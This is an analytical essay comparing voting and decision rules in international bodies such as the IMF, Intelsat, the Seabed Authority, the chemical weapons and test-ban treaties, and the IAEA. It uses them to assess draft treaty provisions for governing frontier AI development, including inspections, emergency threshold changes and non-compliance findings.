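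The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, gives members votes mainly in proportion to their quotas, the sums they pay in. All members share about 5% of the votes equally. Some decisions need 85% of all votes, so members holding more than 15% can block them. The United States has about 16.5% and can block these decisions alone. Japan and China, the next largest, have about 6% each and would need allies.

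According to an IMF table of special majorities, the 85% rule applies to expelling a member and to amending the Articles of Agreement, the IMF's founding treaty. The Articles, as published by Justice Canada, require the same share for any change in quotas. Three fifths of the members must also accept an amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, so a large group of small states can block one too.

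The IMF's original Articles, in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required four fifths of the votes to change quotas. Under that rule, a member would need more than 20% of the votes to block a change alone, and the United States no longer has that share. It still has a veto because the members later raised the threshold.

Quotas determine votes, so the veto also protects the existing distribution of votes. In 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give China and other emerging economies larger quotas. The reform took effect only in 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it for five years. An AI treaty with a similar rule could be unable to change its founders' original voting shares for years.

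Suspending a member's voting rights takes only 70% of the vote. The United States cannot block a suspension alone, but it could with Japan, Germany and Britain, since the four hold about 32%. The IMF's *Third Amendment* requires that the member first have a chance to answer the complaint. If a safety body also set a lower threshold for penalties than for new limits, a large producing state could block new limits by itself but would need allies to block a penalty against it.

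### Intelsat's 12.5%

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Its interim agreement of August 1964 gave each member votes equal to its quota, which was also its share of the costs and ownership. The quotas reflected expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The negotiators also counted long domestic calls, which raised the American share because of calls to and from Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

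The annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1%, apparently with two digits swapped.)

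With 61% of the vote, the United States could have decided everything alone under a simple majority. On 14 important matters, however, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points, so the United States needed a total of 73.5%. The other members together held 39%, so they could pass nothing without the United States.

The Europeans together held 30.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan held the remaining 8.5%, too little to supply the 12.5-point margin if every European refused. But if 60 days passed without a decision on the type of satellite, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly what those three countries had. Europe could delay a launch by two months but could not stop it if all three voted with the United States. On the other ten matters, such as charges and the rules of procedure, the margin stayed at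 12.5 points, so a united Europe could block a decision indefinitely.

The exact match did not last, because each new member reduced everyone's quota in proportion. The three countries' combined share soon fell below 8.5%, so the United States needed at least one more ally. In practice, members settled most matters without a vote.

The United States gave up fairly little. It kept its veto, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Forethought also points out that the United States could have built a network alone but wanted a joint one as a Cold War success. It needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. It also wanted to prevent a private AT&T network that would mainly have served rich countries. It wanted to move quickly, so it kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per state.

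The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but did not have the technology. They accepted the American terms in return for a promise to negotiate permanent ones later, by which time both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk.

Under the interim agreement, newcomers could together hold no more than 17% of the votes, so the American share could not fall below 50.6%. The permanent agreement, in force from February 1973, removed this protection. Votes on the Board of Governors were based on actual use of the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40% of the total, and the other governors shared any excess equally (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, 1981).

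A substantive decision then needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself, but it needed three other governors to join it to block the second. The second route therefore ended the American veto, which the cap alone would have left in place. The American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s, as traffic elsewhere grew.

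### ITER

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has seven members, including the United States, China and Russia. Its 2006 founding agreement requires votes to reflect members' contributions but leaves the distribution to the ITER Council's rules of procedure. Forethought puts the European Union at 45.6% of the votes and the other six members at 9.1% each, which adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

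When ITER decides by a majority of weighted votes, the EU needs one ally to pass a decision, and the other six members can outvote it only if they all agree. But appointing the Director-General, adopting the budget, changing the cost shares, admitting members and amending the agreement all require unanimity. India can therefore block the budget as easily as the EU can, although it pays a fifth as much. The United States and China accepted small voting shares but kept a veto over most decisions that could hurt them.

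### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority uses separate majorities. Four of the 36 seats on its Council go to large consumers of seabed minerals, four to the states that have invested most in mining the seabed, and four to major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Each of these three groups forms a chamber. Another six seats go to developing states with special interests, such as landlocked ones, and 18 keep a regional balance. The developing states in these last 24 seats form the fourth chamber.

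In the Council of the International Seabed Authority, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four states in the consumers' chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 Council members want, but two cannot, because half of a chamber is not a majority. The Council decides by consensus how to share mining revenue.

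The rule is reversed for mining plans. Once the Authority's expert commission recommends one, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors could therefore save a plan that all 34 other members opposed. Separate majorities always favour the outcome that applies when members disagree, so drafters have to choose that outcome carefully.

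The guaranteed American seat is in the consumers' chamber, where the United States would need the votes of two of the other three members to block a decision. The United States has stayed out, but it is doubtful that more votes would have brought it in. The US government signed the 1994 agreement that introduced the chambers, and presidents of both parties have since supported joining. Ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, and in 2012, 34 of the 100 senators said they would vote against it, just enough to defeat it. Many of them objected to any international control over American companies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without going through the Authority.

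### Computing capacity as votes

Suppose a 15-member executive has five producing states and ten others, and each member's votes are proportional to its computing capacity. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, the United States would have 75% of the votes and China 15%. This example assumes that the other three producers have 2% each and the remaining ten states 0.4% each.

If decisions need two thirds of the votes, the United States can pass or block any of them alone, so the other 14 members have no influence.

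With an 80% threshold, the United States needs five more points, which it can get from China or from the other three producers together. The ten non-producers have only four points between them. Blocking a decision takes more than 20%. China and the ten non-producers together have 19%, so 11 of the 15 members could oppose a decision and fail to block it.

With a 90% threshold, the United States and China can each block a decision, and together they can pass one. The other 13 members hold exactly 10% of the votes, so they can neither block a decision nor pass one. The rule therefore produces the same decisions as the two-state council in the November 2025 draft.

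Intelsat's 40% cap would help the smaller members considerably. If the other 14 shared the excess American votes equally, China would have 17.5%, the smaller producers 4.5% each and the non-producers 2.9% each. With a two-thirds threshold, the United States could still block a decision alone, but it would need 26.7 points from other members to pass one. The ten non-producers could supply these without China, and they could block a decision together with one smaller producer.

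The body could instead drop the weights and require separate majorities of three of the five producers and six of the ten other states. Any three producers could then block a decision, as could any five of the other states. Neither the United States nor China could block one alone, and together they would still need a third producer.

| Rule | United States alone can block | China alone can block | Ten non-producers together can block | Fewest members that can block without the United States |
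|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes by capacity | Yes | No | No | None can |
| 80% of votes by capacity | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| 90% of votes by capacity | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Two thirds, with a 40% cap | Yes | No | No | 5 |
| Separate majorities | No | No | Yes | 3 |

Separate majorities also let the body act fairly easily. If each member has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, a proposal passes about 91% of the time, compared with 33% when five members hold vetoes. A proposal to inspect an American site still passes 79% of the time if the United States always votes no.

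But the result depends on who counts as a producer. If the treaty chose producers by their place in the chip supply chain, the United States could be grouped with the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and the votes of two of these allies would be enough to give it a veto in practice. China might then be in the other group, with one vote out of ten. The Montreal Protocol, which uses separate majorities to tighten its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, divides countries into developed and developing, which is an easier distinction to draw.

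A treaty can also combine the two methods. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries shared 1,000 votes and importing countries another 1,000, mostly according to trade, and important decisions needed two thirds of the votes in each group. No country could have more than 400 votes, but that was still enough for the United States, the largest importer, to block a decision. The agreement therefore allowed a defeated proposal to be voted on again, and if a single member's opposition was all that defeated it on the third vote, it passed anyway. Similarly, in the EU's Council of Ministers, at least four governments must oppose a measure to block it under the usual population test.

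### Adapting Intelsat to AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the research organisation Forethought, proposes Intelsat as the model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as an ordinary member.

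Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to states that refrain from training frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or enforcing the agreement, would need two thirds of the votes. The nine founders would together have 67%, just enough to make these decisions on their own.

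Forethought's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a major decision. The draft treaty text leaves this condition out, so the United States could get the extra 14.7 points from later investors and ignore every other founder. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes. If they bought nearly all of the 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have more than two thirds and could take major decisions alone.

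The proposal adds technical checks to the votes. Each founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and the model would be encrypted so that only two thirds of the founders together could unlock it. These checks might restrain the United States better than a vote it could ignore, but Forethought admits that the United States might refuse the switches.

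The interim terms may also suit satellites better than AI. Intelsat's smaller members could wait for a better deal because a poorly chosen satellite would eventually wear out. Forethought would postpone permanent terms until up to five years after AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might have far less reason to share control. But its allies have more to bargain with now than in 1964, since American developers need Dutch machines and Korean memory. They might get more than 15%, though the talks would probably take longer.

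A more basic objection is that Intelsat was a joint venture. Its members voted on how to spend pooled money, so it was reasonable for the largest investor to have the most votes. A regulator decides what its members may do and whether they have broken the rules, and under weighted voting, the states it most needs to check would have the most votes. Forethought suspects that states may accept weighted votes only in lending bodies or where members pay in large sums. Forethought distinguishes its project from a standards agency, but the project would also approve large training runs outside the project and decide which non-members were in good standing. A government with 52% of the votes could block any major enforcement decision against itself.

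Tying votes to computing power also rewards states for accumulating it. This was not a problem for Intelsat, which wanted more traffic, but a safety body may want slower growth. In the example with the 80% threshold, China would gain a veto by expanding its capacity by a little over 40% if all other states' capacity stayed the same. Reserved seats give only states near the cut-off a reason to build, whereas under weighted voting every new data centre brings more votes.

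Drafters could weaken this incentive by compressing the shares. The IMF's quota formula compresses them slightly by raising its result to the power of 0.95. Using square roots of computing capacity would give the United States about 37% of the votes in the example and China about 17%, close to the result of the 40% cap. Expanding capacity by 40% would then increase a state's unadjusted vote by only about 18%. Basing votes on payments to the body's budget would remove the incentive to expand capacity for votes, but a rich state could then buy influence over its own inspections.

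## Rules for inspections and urgent changes

How a voting rule works also depends on what happens when nobody reaches the threshold, as the Seabed Authority's rule for mining plans shows.

Treaties use one of two voting rules for inspections. Under an approval rule, which arms-control negotiators call a green light, an inspection goes ahead only if enough members vote for it. Under an objection rule, which they call a red light, it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the nuclear test-ban talks in the 1990s, says these names bemused observers because inspections are easier under the red-light rule.

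A treaty can require a two-thirds vote either to approve an inspection or to stop one, and the choice determines which side benefits when members don't vote. Suppose that five members of a 15-member executive want an inspection, five oppose it, and five are still waiting for instructions from their capitals. The inspection doesn't happen if the treaty requires ten votes to approve it, but it goes ahead if the treaty requires ten votes to stop it.

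### Inspecting a chemical site

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains an objection rule for challenge inspections. Any member can request an inspection of any place in another member state. It sends the request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Stopping it requires 31 votes, three quarters of the Council's 41 members, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members vote against stopping it, abstain or stay away.

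Fewer members would often be enough to protect an inspection, because neither the state that requested it nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead if nine of the 39 don't vote to stop it.

The Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors, and the host may get only 12 hours' notice before they reach its border. The convention's verification annex then gives the host up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them into the site, and the host may shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. Four and a half days is long enough to wipe many servers, so an AI treaty that copied the vote would also have to shorten this wait.

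### Inspecting a suspected nuclear test

The nuclear test-ban treaty has the opposite default. The text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, requires an inspection request to be based on evidence from the treaty's monitoring stations, a government's own technical intelligence, or both. The Director-General passes the request to the suspected state within six hours and asks for an explanation within 72 hours. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Council's 51 members vote for it, so 22 members can block it by withholding their votes. If the Council approves, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

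The Council doesn't have to wait for the suspected state's explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty, points out that this gives the state a reason to answer quickly, because a prompt and thorough reply might make the inspection unnecessary.

Once the inspectors are in the country, the inspection continues by default. They send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and 26 members must vote within 72 hours to end the inspection. An inspection that began with 30 supporters could therefore continue with ten, as long as no more than 25 members voted to end it. But drilling for radioactive samples, the most intrusive step, needs 26 votes in favour.

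| Decision | If nobody votes | Votes needed to change this | Members who can prevent the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | Goes ahead | 31 of 41 | 11 |
| Start an inspection, nuclear test | Does not happen | 30 of 51 | 22 |
| Continue after the progress report | Continues | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Drill | No drilling | 26 of 51 | 26 |
| Extend beyond 60 days | Inspection ends | 26 of 51 | 26 |
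| End early, as the inspectors recommend | Inspection ends | 34 of 51 | 18 |

### Why the negotiators chose differently

The chemical rule began as an American proposal that the United States later regretted. In 1984 Vice President George Bush proposed a draft that allowed inspections "anytime, anywhere". According to UNIDIR, some people believe the United States never expected the Soviet Union to accept. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the principle in 1988, and American intelligence agencies and arms controllers began arguing about what foreign inspectors might see. In 1991 the United States proposed a much slower procedure.

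After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found out how much Saddam Hussein had hidden from the IAEA. After that, most states wanted strong inspection powers. Australia drafted a compromise that included British ideas for protecting sensitive sites and deterring frivolous inspection requests, and the United States accepted it.

Many of the same diplomats went on to negotiate the test ban. The United States again wanted fast inspections with a low threshold for approval, partly because some of the evidence, such as aftershocks and radioactive xenon, soon disappears. China, India, Israel and Pakistan wanted inspections to be a last resort. Israel worried that hostile neighbours would keep asking to inspect its nuclear site at Dimona. China feared espionage and worried that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council.

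In May 1996 the chair, Jaap Ramaker, proposed that inspections should need approval by a simple majority, or 26 votes. China insisted that this was a matter of substance and should need two thirds, or 34 votes, and said it could not sign the treaty otherwise. The two governments settled on 30, halfway between. This was the only substantive amendment to the chair's text of 28 June.

An easier rule would have made inspections more likely, but China, one of the states the treaty most needed to cover, might have followed through on its threat to stay out. An AI treaty would probably meet the same resistance from both the United States and China.

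In those talks, the United States insisted that governments could base requests on their own intelligence. China and Pakistan objected, and both said they had suffered from false American intelligence. Australia, following a French proposal, suggested different voting procedures for requests based on the shared monitoring network and requests based only on national intelligence. The final treaty has one threshold for both, but separate procedures might help an AI body. If the body's own register of AI chips showed 5,000 missing, an inspection could go ahead unless members objected, but a request that relied on one government's secret evidence would need their approval.

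### Two untested procedures

Nobody has used either procedure. No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, although members have repeatedly asked the secretariat to stay ready for one, according to OPCW (2025). The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Syria's supporters would have needed 31 votes to block the inspection, so the voting rule was hardly the obstacle. Perhaps governments that trust their own intelligence see little to gain from an inspection that might find nothing, and worry about inviting requests against their own sites.

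The test-ban treaty is not in force, so nobody can request an inspection under it. The treaty organization's staff have rehearsed an inspection and planned another rehearsal for 2025, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024). When American officials accused Russia of secret tests in 2019, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (2019) could only suggest that the two countries negotiate visits to each other's test sites.

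We therefore don't know whether a powerful host state would admit inspectors after losing such a vote. The texts show what states were willing to sign, which is useful to negotiators, but they are weak evidence that either rule would work.

### The AI drafts and the chemical precedent

Both AI drafts require approval before a challenge inspection can go ahead. Scher and colleagues write that they modelled their rule on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspections under the convention go ahead by default, while their November 2025 draft requires the consent of both founders.

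Under the convention's rule, nobody on a council of two could stop an inspection that one founder requested of the other, because neither could take part in the decision. On the September draft's council of 15, the same rule would require 12 votes to stop an inspection. If both states in the dispute had seats, any two of the other 13 members could keep the inspection going by withholding their votes. The draft as written seems instead to require eight votes to approve an inspection.

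Neither extreme looks attractive. Under the convention's rule, a government and two allies could send inspectors into a rival's data centres, and the rival would worry about its trade secrets at each inspection. But under a strict approval rule, logs might be lost before eight members had voted for the inspection.

A body could use a different default for each step. An order to preserve logs and leave the chips where they are could take effect at once unless members objected, since it does little harm to an innocent company. Entry to the site, where inspectors might see valuable secrets, would still need approval. The executive would then have a few days to consult without losing the evidence.

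### Reverse consensus at the WTO

The WTO's reverse consensus is the most extreme objection rule, because a panel report that nobody appeals stands unless every member rejects it, including the government that won. Under the trade agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995, the losing government could block a ruling, and this kept two rulings against European rules on banana imports, in 1993 and 1994, from taking effect. In 1997 the WTO adopted new rulings against the European banana rules, and the Europeans could not block them.

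WTO members have never rejected a report in this way. The rule also covers the steps before and after it, the creation of a panel and the authorisation of trade retaliation, so a complaint can proceed without anyone having to collect votes. (The UN Security Council adopted a similar default for Iran, under which sanctions would return unless it voted to keep them lifted.)

Reverse consensus would leave the executive no role in inspections, since the state that requested an inspection would never vote to cancel it. The WTO can accept this because its reports come from panellists who have heard both sides, usually over many months, but an inspection request may rest only on one government's suspicion. The rule would suit requests from the secretariat better, if the secretariat had to publish its evidence first.

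### Limits that go out of date

Drafters also have to choose a default for updating technical limits. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take a long time, as it has at the IAEA. Several treaties have a faster procedure for technical details.

Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can use a decision called an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notification and binds every member, including those that voted against it. A member that can't accept it has to leave the protocol. In 1992 the members used this procedure to move the developed countries' deadline for ending most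 CFC production from 2000 to 1996.

Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment. The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits chemicals called HFCs, did not bind the United States until the country ratified it in 2022. In an AI treaty, lowering a computing threshold could count as an adjustment. If dangerous capabilities came to depend more on the computation used to run models than on that used to train them, a limit on computation for running models would probably require an amendment.

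The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for ships, uses tacit acceptance, meaning that it treats silence as consent. In the 1960s and early 1970s, its members adopted amendments to their main safety convention, but too few governments ratified them. Under the 1974 version of the convention, a technical amendment adopted by two thirds of those voting takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member states or from states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The process normally takes at least 18 months.

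Tacit acceptance is a poor fit for AI. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, so the country with the fastest developers could exempt itself from a new limit. And if drafters weighted objections by computing capacity instead of shipping tonnage, the United States could block any amendment alone, since it has well over half of that capacity.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If the Executive Council recommends a change, members have 90 days to object. A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. Approved changes bind everyone, usually 180 days after notification. In November 2019 the Conference added Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of chemicals under this procedure. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after attackers used a Novichok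 in the English city of Salisbury.

These delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual gain in training efficiency. The last column of the table uses that rate to show how much more a fixed amount of computation could achieve by the time a new limit applied.

| Procedure | Does it bind a state that objects? | Usual minimum wait | Gain in training efficiency meanwhile |
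|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Yes | 6 months after notification | 1.7 times |
| Chemical annex change, no objection | Not applicable | About 9 months after recommendation | 2.3 times |
| IMO tacit acceptance | No | 18 months after adoption | 5.2 times |
| Director-General's order in the AI drafts | Yes | None | None |

A slow procedure can still work if members allow for the delay. If they know a limit will take six months to apply, they can set it 1.7 times lower. Scher and colleagues note that steady threefold progress would give plenty of warning. They worry more about sudden jumps, which members can't plan for in the same way.

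### The 30-day power

Under both AI drafts, the Director-General can act immediately if waiting would pose "a security risk". For the September 2025 draft, *If Anyone Builds It* lists three things the Director-General can change: the computing thresholds for training, the size at which chip clusters are monitored, and the boundaries of restricted research. After 30 days, a change needs the executive's approval to stay in force. The November draft keeps the same three items and the 30-day period, but either founder can refuse approval.

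The founders may not have to wait that long, because Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the Technical Body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed" by any Council member. If that covers emergency orders, the United States could cancel one an hour after it was issued. The text should specify whether the veto is suspended for the 30 days, because the emergency power is much weaker if it isn't.

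The Director-General of the test-ban organisation would have a far weaker power. If a monitoring station broke down, he could arrange temporary cover for up to a year, but only with the Executive Council's approval and the agreement of the states directly affected. These conditions are reasonable for a broken seismometer, but a dangerous training run could be over before anyone had met them.

### A new training method, day by day

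Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about 7.2-fold. If researchers published another method with an equally large effect, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to give the same protection.

There would be little time to lower it. Scher and colleagues say that a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a week on 1,600.

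Suppose a company has 1,600 of these chips and permission to start such a run on day 5. On day 0, the secretariat confirms that the method works and proposes the lower limit to a 15-member executive. Seven members support it, three, including the company's host, oppose it, and five have no instructions. By day 20, three of those five also support it, bringing the total in favour to ten.

Under the approval rule in this example, the new limit needs ten votes. Under the objection rule, it takes effect after 24 hours unless ten members vote against it. Under the 30-day rule, the Director-General imposes it on day 0.

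| Day | Approval rule | Objection rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old limit stays | Old limit stays for 24 hours | New limit applies |
| 1 | Members consult | New limit applies | New limit applies |
| 4 | Vote fails, seven to three | New limit applies | New limit applies |
| 5 | Company starts training | Company cannot start | Company cannot start |
| 12 | Company has its model | No run | No run |
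| 20 | New limit passes with ten votes | New limit applies | Ten members support keeping the limit |
| 30 | Too late for this model | New limit applies | Stays under the September draft, may lapse under the November one |

Under the approval rule, the executive reaches the right decision eight days after the company has finished its model. By then, lowering the limit has no effect on that model, which the company may already have copied or sold.

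The two versions of the 30-day rule differ in what happens when the 30 days end. Ten votes are more than the September draft requires. Under the November draft, only the two founders decide, so the limit lapses if the company's host is a founder and refuses consent. The company could then start on day 31 and finish on day 38, 26 days later than under the approval rule.

As another defence, the November draft allows training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on a whitelist that the Technical Body keeps, and inspectors check the code before the run begins. A new method is therefore forbidden in these runs until somebody approves it, whether or not the threshold changes. But the whitelist works only if inspectors recognise the method in the code, and it doesn't cover smaller runs, which need no approval.

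Neither draft makes clear what happens to a run that is already under way when the limit is lowered. If the company had started on day −2, it would argue that its permission was still valid. Drafters could settle this with one sentence requiring runs above a new limit to pause.

Now suppose the secretariat was wrong, and by day 15 other laboratories have failed to reproduce the result. Under the approval rule, the company has not been affected. Under the objection rule, the company stays under the lower limit until the executive votes to restore the old one. Under the 30-day rule, the lower limit expires automatically unless the executive extends it, which is the best argument for a time limit.

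Drafters could keep most of that advantage without letting one founder end a justified limit by adapting the inspectors' progress report in the test-ban treaty. The secretariat would have to publish a second technical assessment by day 25. The emergency limit would lapse if the secretariat withdrew the warning, but if it confirmed the danger, the limit would continue unless a majority of the executive voted to end it.

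### Who might misuse a fast power

A Director-General with this power could use it against one company. If a firm was about to train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and its rival had just finished training one with the same amount, lowering the limit to 8 × 10²³ would hurt only the first firm. The order might be issued in good faith, but the firm's government would suspect otherwise, particularly if the Director-General came from the rival's country.

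The wording of the drafts allows other abuses. Neither draft defines a security risk. They also do not stop the Director-General from reissuing an order on day 31, so monthly renewals could make a limit permanent without a vote. Both drafts use the word "changes", which could include raising a threshold. A government that wanted to train a larger model to defend its networks might argue that the existing limit was itself the security risk.

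Scher and colleagues discuss misuse mainly as a danger of the whole agreement, because its tracking of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That argument, if correct, supports having an agreement but doesn't show how much power one official should hold under it.

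Existing treaties have more specific safeguards against misuse, though they target governments that request inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council reviews after each inspection whether the requesting state abused its right, and if so considers whether that state should pay some of the cost. Under the test-ban treaty, the CTBTO's Executive Council could also suspend an abusive state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. These penalties would deter abuse by a government that expected to need inspections later. They might also deter a government with a genuine but uncertain suspicion from requesting an inspection, so the review should penalize states for acting in bad faith, not just because an inspection found nothing.

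An AI treaty could apply the same idea to its Director-General, who would have to publish the reasons for an emergency order within a day, leaving out any details that would help someone copy a dangerous method. The Director-General could not repeat an order on the same evidence without a vote. The executive would review each order afterwards and could dismiss a Director-General who had acted in bad faith, though under the November draft either founder could block the dismissal.

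The most useful restriction would be to let the Director-General tighten limits but not loosen them. Tightening a limit by mistake sets a company back a month, but after loosening one by mistake, the executive may be unable to recover a model that somebody trained under the looser limit.

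## Finding a state in non-compliance

A non-compliance finding can stay on a state's record for decades, whereas an emergency order may lapse after 30 days. The IAEA has more experience of non-compliance cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, according to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015). By 2015 its secretariat had reported eight states to the Board of Governors for violating their safeguards agreements, under which the agency checks a state's nuclear material. The Board found six of them in non-compliance, but not South Korea or Egypt.

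### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the procedure. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director-General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it at once. It must also report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The text reprinted by MCIS CNS uses "shall" for each of these duties, but "may" for the penalties the Board can impose if the state doesn't remedy the non-compliance within a reasonable time.

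The drafters were thinking of small projects in which the agency would supply a state with nuclear material and check how the state used it, so the article calls the accused state the "recipient State". Governments later applied the same paragraph to every safeguards agreement, including those that cover a country's whole nuclear industry.

In practice, officials use their judgement long before the Board hears of a case. An inspector whose figures don't match usually asks the plant's operator first. If the answer doesn't help, the matter goes up through the safeguards department, whose head gives the Director-General a monthly list of discrepancies. Most are trivial, such as a broken camera. The Director-General can then call in the state's ambassador or fly to its capital, and often does so before writing to the Board. In North Korea's case, the first gap between declared and measured nuclear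 material was 60 grams, below the 100 grams that count as a discrepancy. Under a strict threshold, the Director-General would not have been told, but after some argument staff told him because they suspected that there was more.

The safeguards agreements give the Board more discretion than the Statute does. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the Board "may" report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board doesn't need proof of a breach, but it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance.

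Commentators have long disagreed about how much of this process the two texts make automatic. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, written after the agency had identified two new Iranian violations, reads "shall" literally and argues that the Board had no choice about reporting them, even though the Security Council already knew about Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2005, reads the requirement less strictly in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He accepts that the Board must report a finding once it has made one, but points out that the Statute sets no deadline. He adds that the Board doesn't have to make a finding at all if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one, even when the Director-General has reported a legal breach.

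On Goldschmidt's reading, governments that want to keep a case away from the Security Council have a strong reason to prevent a finding of non-compliance. They may vote against it even if they privately agree that the state broke the rules.

### A term without a definition

The IAEA's glossary defines non-compliance as a violation of a safeguards agreement, which is circular. Neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on a better definition. Findlay attributes this mostly to governments' fear that others will use a definition against them. Governments also worry about malicious accusations, and they want to be able to treat a bookkeeping error differently from a bomb programme.

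Some breaches are hard to define in advance. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA and later the UN inspectors in Iraq, had to explain on television when obstruction would become serious enough to report. He said that one Iraqi escort car getting a flat tyre on the way to a site was an accident, but two or three might be serious, and when asked he put the line "somewhere between one and two".

Goldschmidt thinks the agency could at least list the clear cases of non-compliance, such as failing to declare nuclear material, producing it in secret, obstructing inspectors, and starting to build a nuclear facility without telling the agency. He also proposes that any special report on one state should count as a report of non-compliance unless the Director-General says otherwise. The risk is that the secretariat would then hide awkward cases in its annual report, which covers every state. Goldschmidt considers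 this unlikely because a breach the secretariat had played down might later turn out to be part of a weapons programme.

Findlay doubts that careful definitions would settle much, since governments would still argue about marginal cases. He is probably right about such cases, but South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material, which is the first item on Goldschmidt's list. A short list would have made it harder for the Board to avoid a finding against them.

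The missing definition became a practical problem with Iran. In November 2003 the Director-General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had committed "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its agreement. He avoided the word "non-compliance", which the United States wanted to use as grounds for referring Iran to the Security Council. The agency's lawyers told him the terms meant the same thing and he could use either. Iran later claimed that its referral was illegal because the inspectors had never found it in non-compliance.

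Findlay approves of the IAEA secretariat's decision to stop using the word "non-compliance", since it leaves the verdict to the Board. Australia argued at the time that avoiding the word was itself political. Both have a point, because officials can't use or avoid the word neutrally if using it leads to a referral to the Security Council.

### The record

The table gives approximate delays, counted from when evidence first reached the agency or the public. The second row for Iran covers the vote that sent its case to the Security Council.

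| Case | First evidence | Decision | For, against, abstaining | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Post-war inspections, May 1991 | July 1991 | 31–1–3 | 2 months |
| Romania | New government's disclosure, April 1992 | June 1992 | No vote | 2 months |
| North Korea | First inspections, June 1992 | April 1993 | 28–2–4 | 10 months |
| North Korea | US announcement on enrichment, October 2002 | February 2003 | 31–0–2 | 4 months |
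| Libya | Its own announcement, December 2003 | March 2004 | No vote | 3 months |
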